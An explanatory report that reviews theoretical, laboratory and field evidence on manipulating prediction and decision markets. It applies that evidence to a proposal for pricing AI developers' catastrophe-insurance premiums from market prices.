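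In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option, the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast, and the exchange cancels all trades on the others. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) summarises a finding by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm that, in some of these markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can still gain by causing a worse option to win.

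For example, a regulator will adopt whichever of safeguards A and B the market gives the better chance of working, and the exchange will cancel trades on the other. The market correctly gives A a 60% chance. It gives B 30%, but one trader knows that the right figure is 55%. If she corrects B to 55%, the regulator picks A, the exchange cancels her trade and she earns nothing. If she pushes B to 61%, the regulator picks B, the worse safeguard, and her trade counts. She pays slightly too much for her last few contracts but buys most of them for less than they are worth. With the logarithmic rule and *b* at $10,000, she earns about $1,270 on average.

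The contract in the running example avoids this problem because it settles whatever the government does. Contracts on the risk *if* the government approves a model, or *if* it requires a certain safeguard, would have the problem. Brown and McCormick cite later work by Yiling Chen on decision-makers who choose partly at random, so that a contract on any option might settle. Approving frontier AI models at random would be hard to defend.

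### When a high price makes the event less likely

A market can also lose information when nobody is manipulating it. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2010), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, study bank supervisors, company directors and others who use a security's price to decide whether to intervene. Traders anticipate the intervention, so the price reflects what the firm will be worth afterwards and may no longer show whether intervention is necessary.

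When a regulator acts on a market's price, there may be no price consistent with what the regulator then does. Suppose a developer poses a 2% risk without an inspection, an inspection cuts that risk by 80%, and the regulator inspects whenever YES trades above 1 cent. If traders expect an inspection, YES is worth 0.4 cents, which is too low to trigger one. If they expect no inspection, YES is worth 2 cents, which triggers one. The same happens for any initial risk between 1% and 5%. The market could settle at exactly 1 cent if the regulator inspected only some of the time at that price, but the price would then be the same for a 2% risk as for a 4% one.

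Bond and colleagues conclude that the market's information and the decision-maker's own information are complements. If the price is 0.4 cents, the developer's risk may be 0.4%, or it may be 2% with traders expecting an inspection to lower it to 0.4%. Only a regulator with at least a rough assessment of its own can tell which. On this account, a market price is a poor replacement for safety evaluations but a more useful addition to them.

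A premium that moves smoothly with the price causes less trouble. Suppose a higher price leads the developer to do more safety work, so that

risk after safety work = risk without it / (1 + price in cents).

If the risk without extra work is 2%, the price settles at 1 cent, because 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. If it is 6%, the price settles at 2 cents. Each starting risk has its own price, so someone who knew the formula could calculate the starting risk from the price. The premium is also right, because the government has to cover the risk that remains after the safety work. Someone would go wrong only by reading the 1-cent price as the risk without the scheme and concluding that the scheme is unnecessary.

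The same feedback makes a successful manipulation worse for the government. If the developer pushes the price from 1 cent to half a cent, it does less safety work, and the risk rises from 1% to 1.33%. The government then collects $500 million for cover that costs it $1.33 billion on average, a shortfall of $833 million, compared with $500 million if the risk had stayed at 1%. Counter-traders gain more from correcting the price, because a contract they buy for half a cent is now worth 1.33 cents instead of 1 cent, and the developer loses more on each contract it sells.

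Forecasters need to predict how policymakers will react to a danger as well as the danger itself. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* models a forecaster deciding how much to spend on research when a policymaker's choice will affect the outcome. The paper describes this situation as common but mostly overlooked by theorists.

### A simulation of a large biased trader

The models above assume that traders reason correctly about one another. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, from January 2026, drops that assumption and simulates an election market with 100 bettors who follow simple rules. Each bettor starts with $100 to $1,000. At each of 100 steps, a bettor receives a noisy signal of the true state of the race, combines it with her previous opinion, and places the bet that suits her budget and attitude to risk. The price then moves with the balance of buying and selling.

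The researchers add one large bettor, a "whale", whose valuation stays at 60 cents when the accurate price starts at about 50. They vary its share of the market's money in steps of 10 percentage points and run each version 100 times. The whale produces a meaningful error once it has about 40% of the money, or roughly 67 times the budget of an average bettor. A whale that pushes the price down has about as much effect as one that pushes it up. Well-informed bettors earn more when the whale is present, as Hanson and Oprea would predict. But the simulated bettors cannot buy better information, and no new bettors arrive with more money, so the simulation omits the response that makes prices more accurate in the Hanson-Oprea model.

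A simplified calculation in the paper gives the error at which the price settles:

price error = whale's share of the money × (whale's valuation − accurate price).

With half the money and a valuation 10 cents too high, the whale keeps the price 5 cents too high. The formula gives an equilibrium price, so this error lasts as long as the whale keeps its share of the money and its valuation, although the paper calls such distortions temporary.

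The paper also examines how fast the price recovers from a shock when bettors herd, meaning that they move their own estimates towards the market price. In these runs the whale has 30% of the money. Small or moderate herding makes little difference. When bettors rely entirely on the price, the error shrinks more slowly and the price swings back and forth. The algebra shows that for the price to recover, bettors must on average give at least some weight to new evidence, rather than only to the current price and their old opinions. The less weight they give it, the longer the error tends to last. The model behind Rasooly and Rozzi's field experiment similarly predicts that a push lasts longer when traders learn more from the price. The condition for recovery is easy to meet in an election, where polls come out daily, but another day without an AI catastrophe gives a trader very little new evidence.

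The simulation's numbers do not carry over to a tail contract, such as one priced at 1 cent, because the simulated price typically differs from the true value by 7 to 30 cents even without a whale. The researchers consider errors of this size realistic because real election markets differ from a leading forecast model by similar amounts.

The formula is more useful than the numbers because, for prices near zero, it also holds for bettors with logarithmic utility, a standard way of modelling people who avoid staking too much of their wealth on one bet. A developer that trades as if the risk were zero halves a 1-cent price when it has as much money in the market as everyone else combined. If the other bettors had $50 million, the developer would need $50 million of its own to halve the price and save $500 million on its premium.

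These bettors do little to correct the price because they are cautious. A bettor with logarithmic utility who believes the risk is 1% and can buy YES at half a cent stakes only about 0.5% of her money. In the earlier calculation, it took $56 million of purchases to make the push unprofitable for a developer that gives up 4% interest. Bettors this cautious would need a combined wealth of about $11 billion to buy that much, whereas the risk-neutral traders in the Hanson-Oprea model would need only the $56 million.

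## What happened when researchers put manipulators into laboratory markets?

Researchers who run a laboratory market know what the price should be, because they decide what each asset pays and hand out the information about it. They can pay some participants to distort the price and measure the damage, which is rarely possible on a real exchange. The early experiments found almost no damage, but later ones, which gave manipulators stronger incentives, found a good deal.

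### Early experiments

Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter published one of these tests in 2006. As Deck and colleagues describe it, the traders dealt in an asset that would pay one of three amounts. If the true amount was the middle one, half the traders learned that the asset would not pay the lowest amount, and the other half learned that it would not pay the highest. No trader knew the true amount, but the two clues together were enough to work it out. Without manipulators, trading combined the clues, and the price revealed the true amount.

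The researchers then offered some of the traders a bonus that depended on the median trade price, so those traders gained by pushing the price up. The other traders knew the direction of the push and allowed for it, and the manipulation had no effect. This bonus is the closest in these experiments to the premium rule, because a developer's premium also depends on the price itself. But the manipulators paid for their own trading losses and had the free-rider problem described earlier.

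*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, by Oprea, Porter and colleagues, studied people who watch a market without trading in it. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader received a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Observers, who saw only the market, guessed 0 or 100 and earned a fixed prize if they were right. In some sessions, a group of manipulators had the same target value and earned a bonus that rose with the share of observers who guessed it. The researchers chose the target without regard to the asset's true value, and the manipulators also kept their ordinary trading profits or losses.

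Prices moved in the right direction but did not reach the level that the combined clues justified. Observers still guessed better than chance. The manipulators tried to move prices, but *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports no evidence that this made observers' forecasts less accurate. Deck and colleagues add that prices were no less informative.

The guesses of an observer who can choose only 0 or 100 are a crude measure of price distortion. If the correct price is 20 and manipulators raise it to 45, she still guesses 0, but a premium that follows the price would more than double.

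### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to give manipulators the best chance of succeeding. They kept the 0-or-100 asset and the clues that were right two-thirds of the time, and gave one clue to each of eight traders. The correct price was 94 if six of the eight clues pointed to 100, and 20 if only three did. Each session had 20 three-minute rounds, and traders started every round with 300 units of laboratory money.

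Observers could now show how confident they were by dividing 100 units between the two outcomes, under a payoff schedule that rewarded honest probabilities. An observer who thought the chance of an outcome was 80% did best by putting 85 units on it, which earned her 71 if she was right and 15 if she was wrong. An observer with no information did best by splitting the units evenly, which guaranteed her 50.

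Unlike the earlier manipulators, this one knew the true outcome, had 1,200 units (a third of all the money in the market), and earned a bonus that depended only on how much the observers put on the wrong outcome. The bonus came to $6.25 for a round if they put half their money there on average, and $12.50 if they put all of it there. Also, only one manipulator traded at a time, so nobody could leave the work to a partner. A manipulator was active in 16 of the 20 rounds. The traders and observers knew that one might be present, but not when.

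The researchers ran two comparison sessions without manipulators. Traders had the usual 300 units in one and 450 in the other, which matched the total cash in the manipulated market. The extra money alone did not make the price inaccurate. The correlation between the average price and the correct price was 0.69 in the ordinary session and 0.59 in the session with extra cash. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, indistinguishable from no relationship.

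The thirty observers in that session did no better. Ten had been observers before, ten had been traders, and ten were new. None of the three groups' forecasts tracked the correct price. The newcomers followed price movements and did worse than guessing, as their forecasts had a correlation of −0.51 with the true outcome. People who had been observers before tended to move against the price, so they avoided that mistake, but their forecasts still didn't predict the outcome.

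The manipulators used different tactics. In the last four rounds, two pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth, and one kept it flat. On average, prices ended closer to 50 when a manipulator was present, and participants made about 26 trades per round instead of 16. So the manipulators mostly made the price uninformative rather than consistently wrong.

The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, although profit did not count towards their pay. The ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their starting money in those rounds. Deck and colleagues found this worrying because people usually expect trading losses to discourage manipulation. The manipulators knew the true outcome, which may explain part of their profit. A developer that knows more than outsiders about its own systems could have a similar advantage.

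### What the standing orders still showed

The manipulators distorted the market's prices more than its list of standing bids and asks. They took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and asks, because they often accepted other people's offers. Accepting an offer produces a trade, which affects the price, but adds no new order to the list.

Deck and colleagues counted "excess bids", the number of standing offers to buy minus the number of standing offers to sell. In rounds with a manipulator, this averaged −4.0 when the asset was worthless and −1.9 when it was worth 100, a statistically significant difference. The average price was 55 when the asset was worthless and 59 when it was worth 100, a gap that could easily be chance. The five observers who earned the most followed excess bids and ignored prices, while the five who earned the least followed prices.

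This clue would have been hard to use in practice. Both averages are negative, so an observer who read "more sellers than buyers" as a sign of a worthless asset would have drawn the same conclusion in both cases. She needed to know what was normal when a manipulator was present. The comparison also covers only eight rounds of each kind, and nobody had told the manipulators that the order list mattered. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator would exploit observers who trusted the list.

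The main result has a similar weakness. The researchers ran one session of each type, so all 16 manipulated rounds involved the same eight traders, and a different eight might have coped better. The manipulators were also chosen from the better traders in earlier sessions. The experiment shows that a manipulator can make a price uninformative, but not how often that would happen.

### What changed between the experiments

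The three studies differ in many ways at once.

| | Hanson, Oprea and Porter | Oprea and colleagues | Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manipulator's bonus depended on | The median trading price | The share of observers who guessed the target | The money observers put on the wrong outcome |
| Trading losses reduced the manipulator's pay | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulators active at one time | Several | Several | One |
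| The manipulator knew the true outcome | No | No | Yes |

The traders in the 2006 study also knew which way the manipulators would push the price. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, the direction depended on an outcome that only the manipulator knew, so an ordinary trader who suspected manipulation could not tell whether to correct the price up or down. This difference fits the theory that other traders can cancel a bias only if they can predict it.

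Because everything changed together, these three studies cannot show which difference caused the harm. A later experiment helps to separate them. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) gave manipulators no more money than anyone else and made them pay for their own trading losses. The manipulators still did substantial harm.

Their experiment ran at the University of Exeter in 14 sessions of 12 students, with 14 markets per session, or 196 in total. Eight students traded, and four acted as managers who chose a policy after watching the prices. Each of three equally likely states of the world had an asset that paid 10 units if that state was the true one. As in the 2006 study, half the traders learned that one of the two untrue states was false, and the other half learned that the other was. Trading lasted two minutes in each market.

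The managers then voted for one of three policies, each suited to one state, or for the status quo. The right policy earned each manager 400 units, a wrong one cost 400, and the status quo paid 100. In about half the markets, two of the traders were manipulators. They earned 1,000 units each if the managers chose the policy for the state that the manipulators knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers chose either of the other two.

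Each trader started a market with cash and assets worth about 250 units. A manipulator stood to gain 1,400 units, more than five times that amount, by turning the correct decision into the one they wanted, so losing money on trades was a minor cost.

### How two ordinary traders hid the truth

Call the states A, B and C, and suppose B is true. The manipulators and two honest traders learn that A is false. The other four traders learn that C is false. The manipulators buy asset A, which they know to be worthless. The other four traders still think A might be true, so they see nothing odd in its price. Assets A and B therefore trade at similar prices, and the price of C falls towards zero.

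The two honest traders in the manipulators' group know that A is false, and they can now infer from the low price of C that C is false too, so B must be true. They buy B and would like to sell A, but the rules prohibit short sales, so each can sell only the five units she started with. The other four traders never learn which of A and B is true.

Choo and colleagues' model of this process predicts that manipulators can conceal the true state but cannot make the false asset more expensive than the true one. In the experiment, manipulators did conceal the true state. The typical price of the true asset fell below its value, and the false asset traded at around half that value. In a quarter to a third of the manipulated markets, a false asset finished with the highest price.

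| Manipulators in the market | What the others knew | True asset had the highest price | Votes for the correct policy | Correct policy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | That there were none | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| No | That there was a 50% chance of manipulators | 95% | 71% | 76% |
| Yes | That there were manipulators | 75% | 53% | 59% |
| Yes | That there was a 50% chance of manipulators | 68% | 47% | 43% |

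The managers adopted the manipulators' preferred policy in about a fifth of the manipulated markets. Including trading gains and losses, the manipulators earned an average of 605 units when everyone knew about them and 667 when the others were unsure. If they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly, they would have earned 250.

Warning the other traders that manipulators were present helped a little. They could then trade against the manipulators, but they still did not know which of the three assets the manipulators wanted to inflate.

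### What suspicion did to the managers

The second row of the table shows the effect of the possibility of manipulation alone, since there were no manipulators. Prices pointed to the truth as often as in the first row. A manager who always voted for the policy with the highest-priced asset would have earned 374 of a possible 400 units if her vote had been decisive, but the managers' actual votes were worth 237. Many managers chose the status quo, and some voted against the price.

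The statistical support for this effect is moderate. The fall in votes for the correct policy, about 16 percentage points, is just short of significant at the 5% level, and the rise in votes for the status quo is just significant. There were only seven sessions of each kind.

Some caution was reasonable, since there was an even chance that manipulators were at work, but the managers were too cautious. Across the markets with and without manipulators, a manager in these sessions who followed the highest price would have earned 242 on average, compared with 100 from always choosing the status quo.

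When manipulators were present, the managers' votes were worth less than 100, so the managers would have done better to ignore the market. Following the highest price would still have beaten the status quo on average, though not in every session. The managers lost money because 21% to 30% of their votes went against the highest price. They could have decided whether to trust that price by comparing it with the second-highest. When it was at least four times the second-highest, it belonged to the true asset in 25 of 28 manipulated markets. The managers saw every trade but not the standing bids and asks, so they could not have used the clue that Deck and colleagues found in them.

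Suspicion of manipulation is unavoidable when a market price affects an AI developer's premium, because the developer's motive is public. If a formula sets the premium, suspicion does not affect it, and the developer pays less when the price falls. If officials weigh the price alongside other evidence, they may discount an accurate price because they distrust it. A risky developer would gain if officials stopped trusting a high price and returned to a flat fee. Similarly, a manipulator in the experiment received 100 units when the managers gave up and kept the status quo, 500 more than when they chose correctly.

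Choo and colleagues cite experiments by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) that compared markets with groups who shared information by talking, when some participants had a reason to mislead the others. The markets did better, but both the participants and outside observers trusted the groups more.

### A robot that buys early and sells late

Two other experiments used a computer program as the manipulator so that its behaviour would always be the same. In *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market*, published in 2009, the economists Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz had 12 people trade an asset with either a high or a low value, which only three of them knew. This study's program had no information about the value. It bought a fixed number of shares at the start of each period and sold them later. When the true value was low, the last price of the period was significantly higher with the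 program than without it. When the true value was high, the market spread the insiders' information very well.

The follow-up, Veiga and Vorsatz's *Information aggregation in experimental asset markets in the presence of a manipulator* (2010), varied what the insiders knew. The robot raised the average price only when the asset had its lowest possible value and the insiders knew that value exactly. According to Deck and colleagues, the robot did not significantly change the last price this time. A premium based on the closing price would therefore have avoided the distortion that affected one based on the average price, whereas the usual worry is that a last-minute push will distort the closing price.

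The robot made money even though its program ignored profit. Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets*, a working-paper version of the follow-up, report that it always earned more than the average trader. Some insiders with partial information were worse off because of it. Together with the profits of Deck and colleagues' manipulators, this weakens the assumption that someone who trades for reasons other than profit must lose money to other traders. In the Hanson-Oprea model, those losses attract informed traders.

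The robot had no outside stake, however, and unwound its position within minutes. A developer that wanted a low price all year could not sell YES and buy it back right away.

### When the price decides which contract counts

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether traders with no stake in the decision actually mislead a decision market. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour market, and excluded the nearly half of candidates who failed a test on the rules.

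The participants traded on two urns, A and B, each with 32 or 68 black balls out of 100, and knew the exact contents. A computer program tried to draw a black ball, using only the two market prices to choose an urn. A trader could gain by pushing the better urn's price below the worse urn's if the worse urn's contract offered more profit.

Each of the 398 participants in the first experiment traded alone against an automated market maker for eight rounds, under one of four rules. The decision-maker drew from both urns, picked one at random, always picked the urn with the higher price (a fixed rule), or was more likely to pick the higher-priced urn (a probabilistic rule). In theory, the probabilistic rule discourages manipulation because the trader might lose money on the urn she mispriced.

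The participants did manipulate prices, but only a little. When the decision-maker drew from both urns, participants had no reason to mislead, and the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 points. In rounds where they could profit by misleading the decision-maker, the error was about 6 points higher under both the fixed and the probabilistic rule. Under the fixed rule, the worse urn had the higher price in 21.8% of all rounds, compared with 17.4% when the decision-maker drew from both urns.

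The probabilistic rule did not reduce manipulation, and it led to more mistakes. The decision-maker drew from the worse urn 40.2% of the time, almost twice as often as with the fixed rule. A rule with less randomness would have led to fewer mistakes, but Teschner and colleagues doubt that any probabilistic rule would beat the fixed rule, because there was so little manipulation to remove.

A second experiment paired the traders, so that neither could be sure of making the last move. Teschner and colleagues conclude that the presence of another trader eliminated manipulation, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the 6 points in the first experiment. The fixed rule changed the pricing error by −0.6 points relative to a random choice, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

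Participants could also see a clock, so a trader who wanted to mislead others could wait until the last second. The researchers mention a real exchange for political contracts, the American Civics Exchange, which awarded prizes based on prices at a monthly deadline. In its first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, and the exchange switched to an unannounced closing time.

These traders had no stake outside the market, so the study cannot show how a developer would behave. It is mainly relevant to contracts that settle only if a regulator makes a particular choice, unlike the contract in the running example.

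### How close do these markets come to an AI premium?

The later experiments resemble the premium rule in the size of the manipulator's outside stake relative to other traders' money, though they may understate it. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, a manipulator could earn at most $12.50 in a round, and the eight ordinary traders together had about $12 to trade with, at the exchange rate of the session without manipulators. In the running example, the developer could save up to $1 billion, while $56 million of purchases by counter-traders could be enough to make the half-cent push unprofitable.

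Everyone would also know that a developer wants a lower price. Only the 2006 study combined a known direction with manipulators who cared about the price, and the other traders coped with the manipulation. But those manipulators shared the work and paid for their own losses. In the experiments where manipulators had the strongest incentives, the other traders never knew which way they would push. None of these experiments tested a rich, single-minded manipulator whose direction everyone knew, which is the case closest to the developer's, and the results of the most similar experiments disagree.

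Few traders would know much about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and some experiments also had few informed traders. In the 2009 robot study, three of 12 people knew the asset's value. In Choo and colleagues' design, only two honest traders could work out the truth once manipulation began. But no outsider has information that good about an AI catastrophe, and the people with the best information may work for the developer.

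The traders were also given a fixed amount of information. Nobody could pay for better research, and nobody new could enter the market when the price looked wrong. Research and entry are the two responses that would make a market more accurate in the Hanson-Oprea theory, so the experiments test only whether the traders already present can cope with a manipulator.

Laboratory rounds also end after two or three minutes, and the asset pays out at once, so holding a price down costs no interest. Manipulation is cheaper in that respect, since interest makes up most of the developer's cost in the running example. Counter-trading is easier too, because traders learn within minutes whether they were right. Outside the laboratory, someone who buys YES on a catastrophe with a 1% yearly risk loses her whole stake in 99 years out of 100, even if her estimate is perfect.

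The participants were students, members of a university volunteer pool, or online workers, playing for small sums. Deck and colleagues paid an average of $33 a day, and Teschner and colleagues paid about $2.50 for 15 minutes. Professional traders might correct a price faster, but a developer trying to manipulate it could hire professionals too.

The greatest difference is in the odds. Every experiment started with chances of about a third to a half, and its assets traded far from zero. Deck and colleagues' two sessions without manipulators included six rounds in which the combined clues put the chance of a payout at 1.5%, so the correct price was 1.5 out of 100. Average prices in those rounds ranged from 44 to 59, partly because no trader's own clue could justify an estimate below 33. Markets this inaccurate without manipulators cannot show whether traders would notice a contract falling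 from 1 cent to half a cent.

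## What happened when researchers placed random bets in real markets?

On real exchanges, unlike in the laboratory markets, traders can do research and new traders can join. But nobody knows the correct price, so it is hard to tell what effect a suspected manipulator had. If someone sells a large block of YES contracts on a candidate and the price falls from 54 cents to 50 and stays there, the sale may have pushed the price down, or the seller may have heard about a bad poll before anyone else. If the price recovers, other traders may have corrected the price, or a good poll may have come out.

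Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, faced this problem when they studied suspected manipulation in past election betting, because they did not know why anyone had traded. Researchers can avoid it by making trades themselves and choosing at random whether to buy or sell. Good and bad news then affects the markets where they bought and the markets where they sold equally, on average. If prices in the two groups still differ a month later by more than luck would explain, the bets caused the difference.

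### Cancelled bets at the racetrack

At a racetrack, winning bettors share a pool of the money bet, so a large bet on one horse reduces its payout and changes the odds. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses and later cancelled them. He compared each horse he bet on with another that had similar odds before the bet.

Camerer's bets visibly moved the odds and drew a little extra money from other people, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he cancelled them after about 12 minutes, and the effect had vanished within about 20.

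Camerer changed his explanation. In a working-paper version, *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1996) concluded that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. The published article suggests that some did and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. If the later explanation is right, a market where more bettors treat such bets as information could be easier to mislead.

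The experiment tests only whether other people follow a large bet, because cancelling the bet took the money back out of the pool, whereas a developer would leave its money in. Rhode and Strumpf add that an early racetrack bet is not very convincing, because most of the money arrives just before the race and someone with inside information would wait, since attracting other bettors to the horse would shrink her winnings. A trader who buys an event contract fixes her payout when she buys, so she has no such reason to wait, and other traders have more reason to take an early trade seriously.

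### Eleven pushes in an election market

The Iowa Electronic Markets are a small exchange at the University of Iowa, where people could stake between $5 and $500 on elections. About a thousand people traded there on the 2000 presidential race, for a total of $167,000. One of the two researchers made 11 planned attempts to move prices in the last 110 days of the campaign, roughly ten days apart, and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones share index to choose which party to back. In one of the 11, he sold everything he held. He traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, to give the price changes a good chance of lasting.

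The exchange offered two contracts on each candidate. One paid $1 if the candidate won the most votes nationally, and the other paid according to the candidate's share of the vote. Seven of the pushes targeted one type of contract and four targeted both, for a total of 15 bets. The bets totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in these markets. A typical push equaled 28% of an average day's trading in the winner contract and almost twice an average day's trading in the less traded vote-share contract.

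The bets moved prices by about 4% on average in the first half hour. Other traders undid half of the change within two hours and all of it within twelve. But the effects of bets placed in the second half of the campaign took about a day to disappear, even though the market had grown. Rhode and Strumpf found this surprising and suggest that traders who joined late may have been less experienced.

Because there were two contracts on the same vote, the researchers could also check what other traders believed. If traders had taken a push in one contract for real news about the election, they would have changed the price of the other too, but it barely moved. When the researchers pushed both contracts at once, the effect lasted about a day, perhaps because someone with real information would also have traded in both. A developer that wanted to look like an informed seller might therefore have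 to push several related contracts, which would cost more.

The results suggest that traders can quickly correct a one-off push when an election is close, polls come out often and many people are watching. They are weaker evidence about a sustained push. Because of the $500 limit, traders in Iowa had little reason to fear that one wealthy person would keep buying, whereas a developer could keep selling until its cash ran out. The margin of error is also wide, with eleven pushes in two linked markets, so the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

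### Pushes in 817 markets at once

To get enough markets to detect such an effect, Rasooly and Rozzi used Manifold, a website where users can create a market on almost any question and an automated market maker sets the price. During the main experiment, traders used a currency called Mana. They could buy 100 Mana for $1 but could convert it only into charitable donations, at the same rate.

Even so, prices on Manifold were good forecasts, since events priced at around 40% happened about 40% of the time. Users also cared what their Mana was worth. In April 2024 Manifold announced that, after a grace period, it would cut the rate at which Mana could be converted into charitable donations by a factor of ten. Over the next week, the value of donations to the most popular charity rose more than 200-fold.

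Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each of 817 markets to one of three groups. In the first group they bought YES until the price rose 5 percentage points, in the second they bought NO until it fell 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They made no further trades, and recorded each market's price every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

The bets opened a 10-point gap between the raised and the lowered markets. The table shows how much of the gap remained later, and the reversion, which is the share of the shock that later trading had undone. The last two columns compare the raised and lowered markets separately with the untouched markets.

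| Time since the push | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Reversion | Left of a 5-point rise | Left of a 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Prices are harder to compare as time passes and news accumulates, so the margin of error on the gap grew from about 1 point after a week to nearly 3 points after 60 days. The gap at 60 days is still far too large to be luck, and it remains when the researchers leave out the 46 markets that had already settled, whose prices no earlier bet could affect.

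The last column matters most for a developer, because a developer would push the price down. The effect of downward pushes seems to have faded faster than that of upward ones, and after 60 days it could not be distinguished from zero. Among markets that had not yet settled, 2.6 points remained, which is distinguishable from zero. The difference between upward and downward pushes may be chance, since the researchers' test could not rule out that their effects are equal.

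The researchers also checked whether a bet in one market had affected others in the sample. They used a language model to flag related questions and kept only one from each set. The one-week gap was the same.

### Hours or months

Whether a single push is profitable depends on whether the price recovers as fast as in Iowa or as slowly as on Manifold. Suppose that in the running example the government charges the average price over the year, and the contract trades against the automated market maker with *b* at $10 million. At the start of the year, the developer pushes the price from 1 cent to half a cent, then makes no more trades. This costs it about $300,000 even if others push the price back, because later trades do not change what its contracts pay out.

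If the price recovered as fast as in the Iowa markets, the developer would save roughly $230,000 on its premium, the equivalent of about four hours at the lower price and slightly less than it spent. If it recovered at Manifold's speed, the developer would save between $40 million and $57 million in the first 60 days alone. The lower figure assumes that a fall fades as fast as the last column of the table suggests. A one-off push is therefore worthwhile unless the correction is quick and nearly complete. Neither set of markets shows how fast a 1-cent contract would recover, so these sums only show how much the savings depend on the speed of recovery.

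### Why traders undid only part of the push

Rasooly and Rozzi explain partial reversion with a model in which traders have different opinions, limited budgets and a dislike of risk. If an outsider buys YES and the price rises from 50 cents to 55, traders who think the event is unlikely buy more NO, and those who think it is likely hold less YES. Both reactions lower the price. But each trader changes her position only a little, because a larger bet would be riskier, so the price settles above 50.

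In a simulation with 11 traders, whose estimates of the chance were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, later trading undid about 40% of the push. With 21 traders it undid 57%, and with 61 traders 82%. More traders bring more money, so each has to take less risk. Traders also undo more of the push when they agree. When all 11 initially put the chance at 50%, they undid 52%.

The model also allows traders to learn from the price. A trader's opinion becomes

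revised opinion = λ × price + (1 − λ) × original opinion,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how much weight she gives the price. Take a trader whose own estimate is 40% and whose λ is 0.4. At a price of 50 cents her revised opinion is 44%. After the push to 55 cents it is 46%, so the push itself has persuaded her that the event is a little more likely, and she has less reason to sell. In the simulations with 11 traders, reversion fell from 40% when λ was zero to 16% when λ was 0.8. When traders relied on the price alone, nothing reversed.

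The field experiment did not measure λ. In the 11-trader simulation, caution and small budgets alone leave 60% of the push in place, so the slow recovery on Manifold does not prove that traders believed the false price. Comparing markets where traders had other sources to check with markets where they did not gives better evidence on learning.

### Which markets recovered faster

For about 9% of the markets, the same question appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose estimates Manifold users often discuss. The researchers expected users in these markets to rely less on Manifold's price. They also compared busy markets with quiet ones, usually by splitting the sample at the median.

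| Type of market | Reversion after a week | Reversion in the other markets | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| More traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| More comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| More trading in total | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two types of market were alike. All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the one for recent trading has a *p*-value below the usual 5% threshold. The researchers did not choose which markets had these features, so something else about popular questions may explain why their prices recover faster.

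The pattern also holds in the most active markets. Reversion was 37% in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, and 46% in the quarter with the most total trading. Both groups still showed a clear gap after a week. A catastrophe contract would probably recover faster if there were a respected outside forecast of the same event, for example from an expert survey like the one Trout proposed. The Metaculus comparison supports this, but it rests on only about 76 markets.

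### The same test with dollars

In September 2024 Manifold introduced markets in a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at close to one for one, less a 5% withdrawal fee. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025. They moved prices by 4 points instead of 5 because their first results were already circulating and repeated 5-point moves might have looked suspicious. There were too few markets for a control group.

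The price gap between raised and lowered markets began at 8 points. It fell to 5.9 points after a day and 4.6 after six days, a 42% reduction. The margin of error on the six-day figure is almost 3 points. The full sample ends there because Manifold then announced the end of Sweepcash and suspended most of the markets.

This reversion looks faster than in the main experiment, but the dollar markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, reversion was 43% with dollars and 51% with Mana, so play money probably does not explain why the pushes lasted. The dollar pushes were tiny, averaging $15.72 with a maximum of $175, so they don't show how traders would behave with millions at stake.

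### What the sample left out

Artificial intelligence was the most common topic in the main experiment, with 103 markets. None of them resembled the tail contract in the running example, because the researchers excluded several kinds of market for practical reasons.

**Prices near 0% or 100%.** The researchers excluded any market where moving the price 5 percentage points in either direction would have cost more than 200 Mana ($2). Under Manifold's pricing formula, no amount of money can push a price from 5% to zero, so this rule removed every market at 5% or below. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about contracts priced at 1 cent.

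In theory, such a contract would recover more easily in one respect, because restoring its price takes little money. At 50 cents, pushing the price down 5 points takes about as much money as pushing it back. At 1 cent, halving the price takes about 140 times as much money as restoring it, under both the simplest version of Manifold's formula and the logarithmic rule. A shortage of money among counter-traders, which slows recovery in the researchers' model, would therefore matter much less, though recovery would still require someone who wanted to buy.

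The $2 limit also kept out deep markets, which a government that relied on a price would presumably want. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price push of a given size to fade more slowly in a deeper market. Moving the price costs more there, but so does moving it back, and traders may take an expensive bet as a sign that the buyer knows something. They expect recovery to be faster with more traders, but not with more depth.

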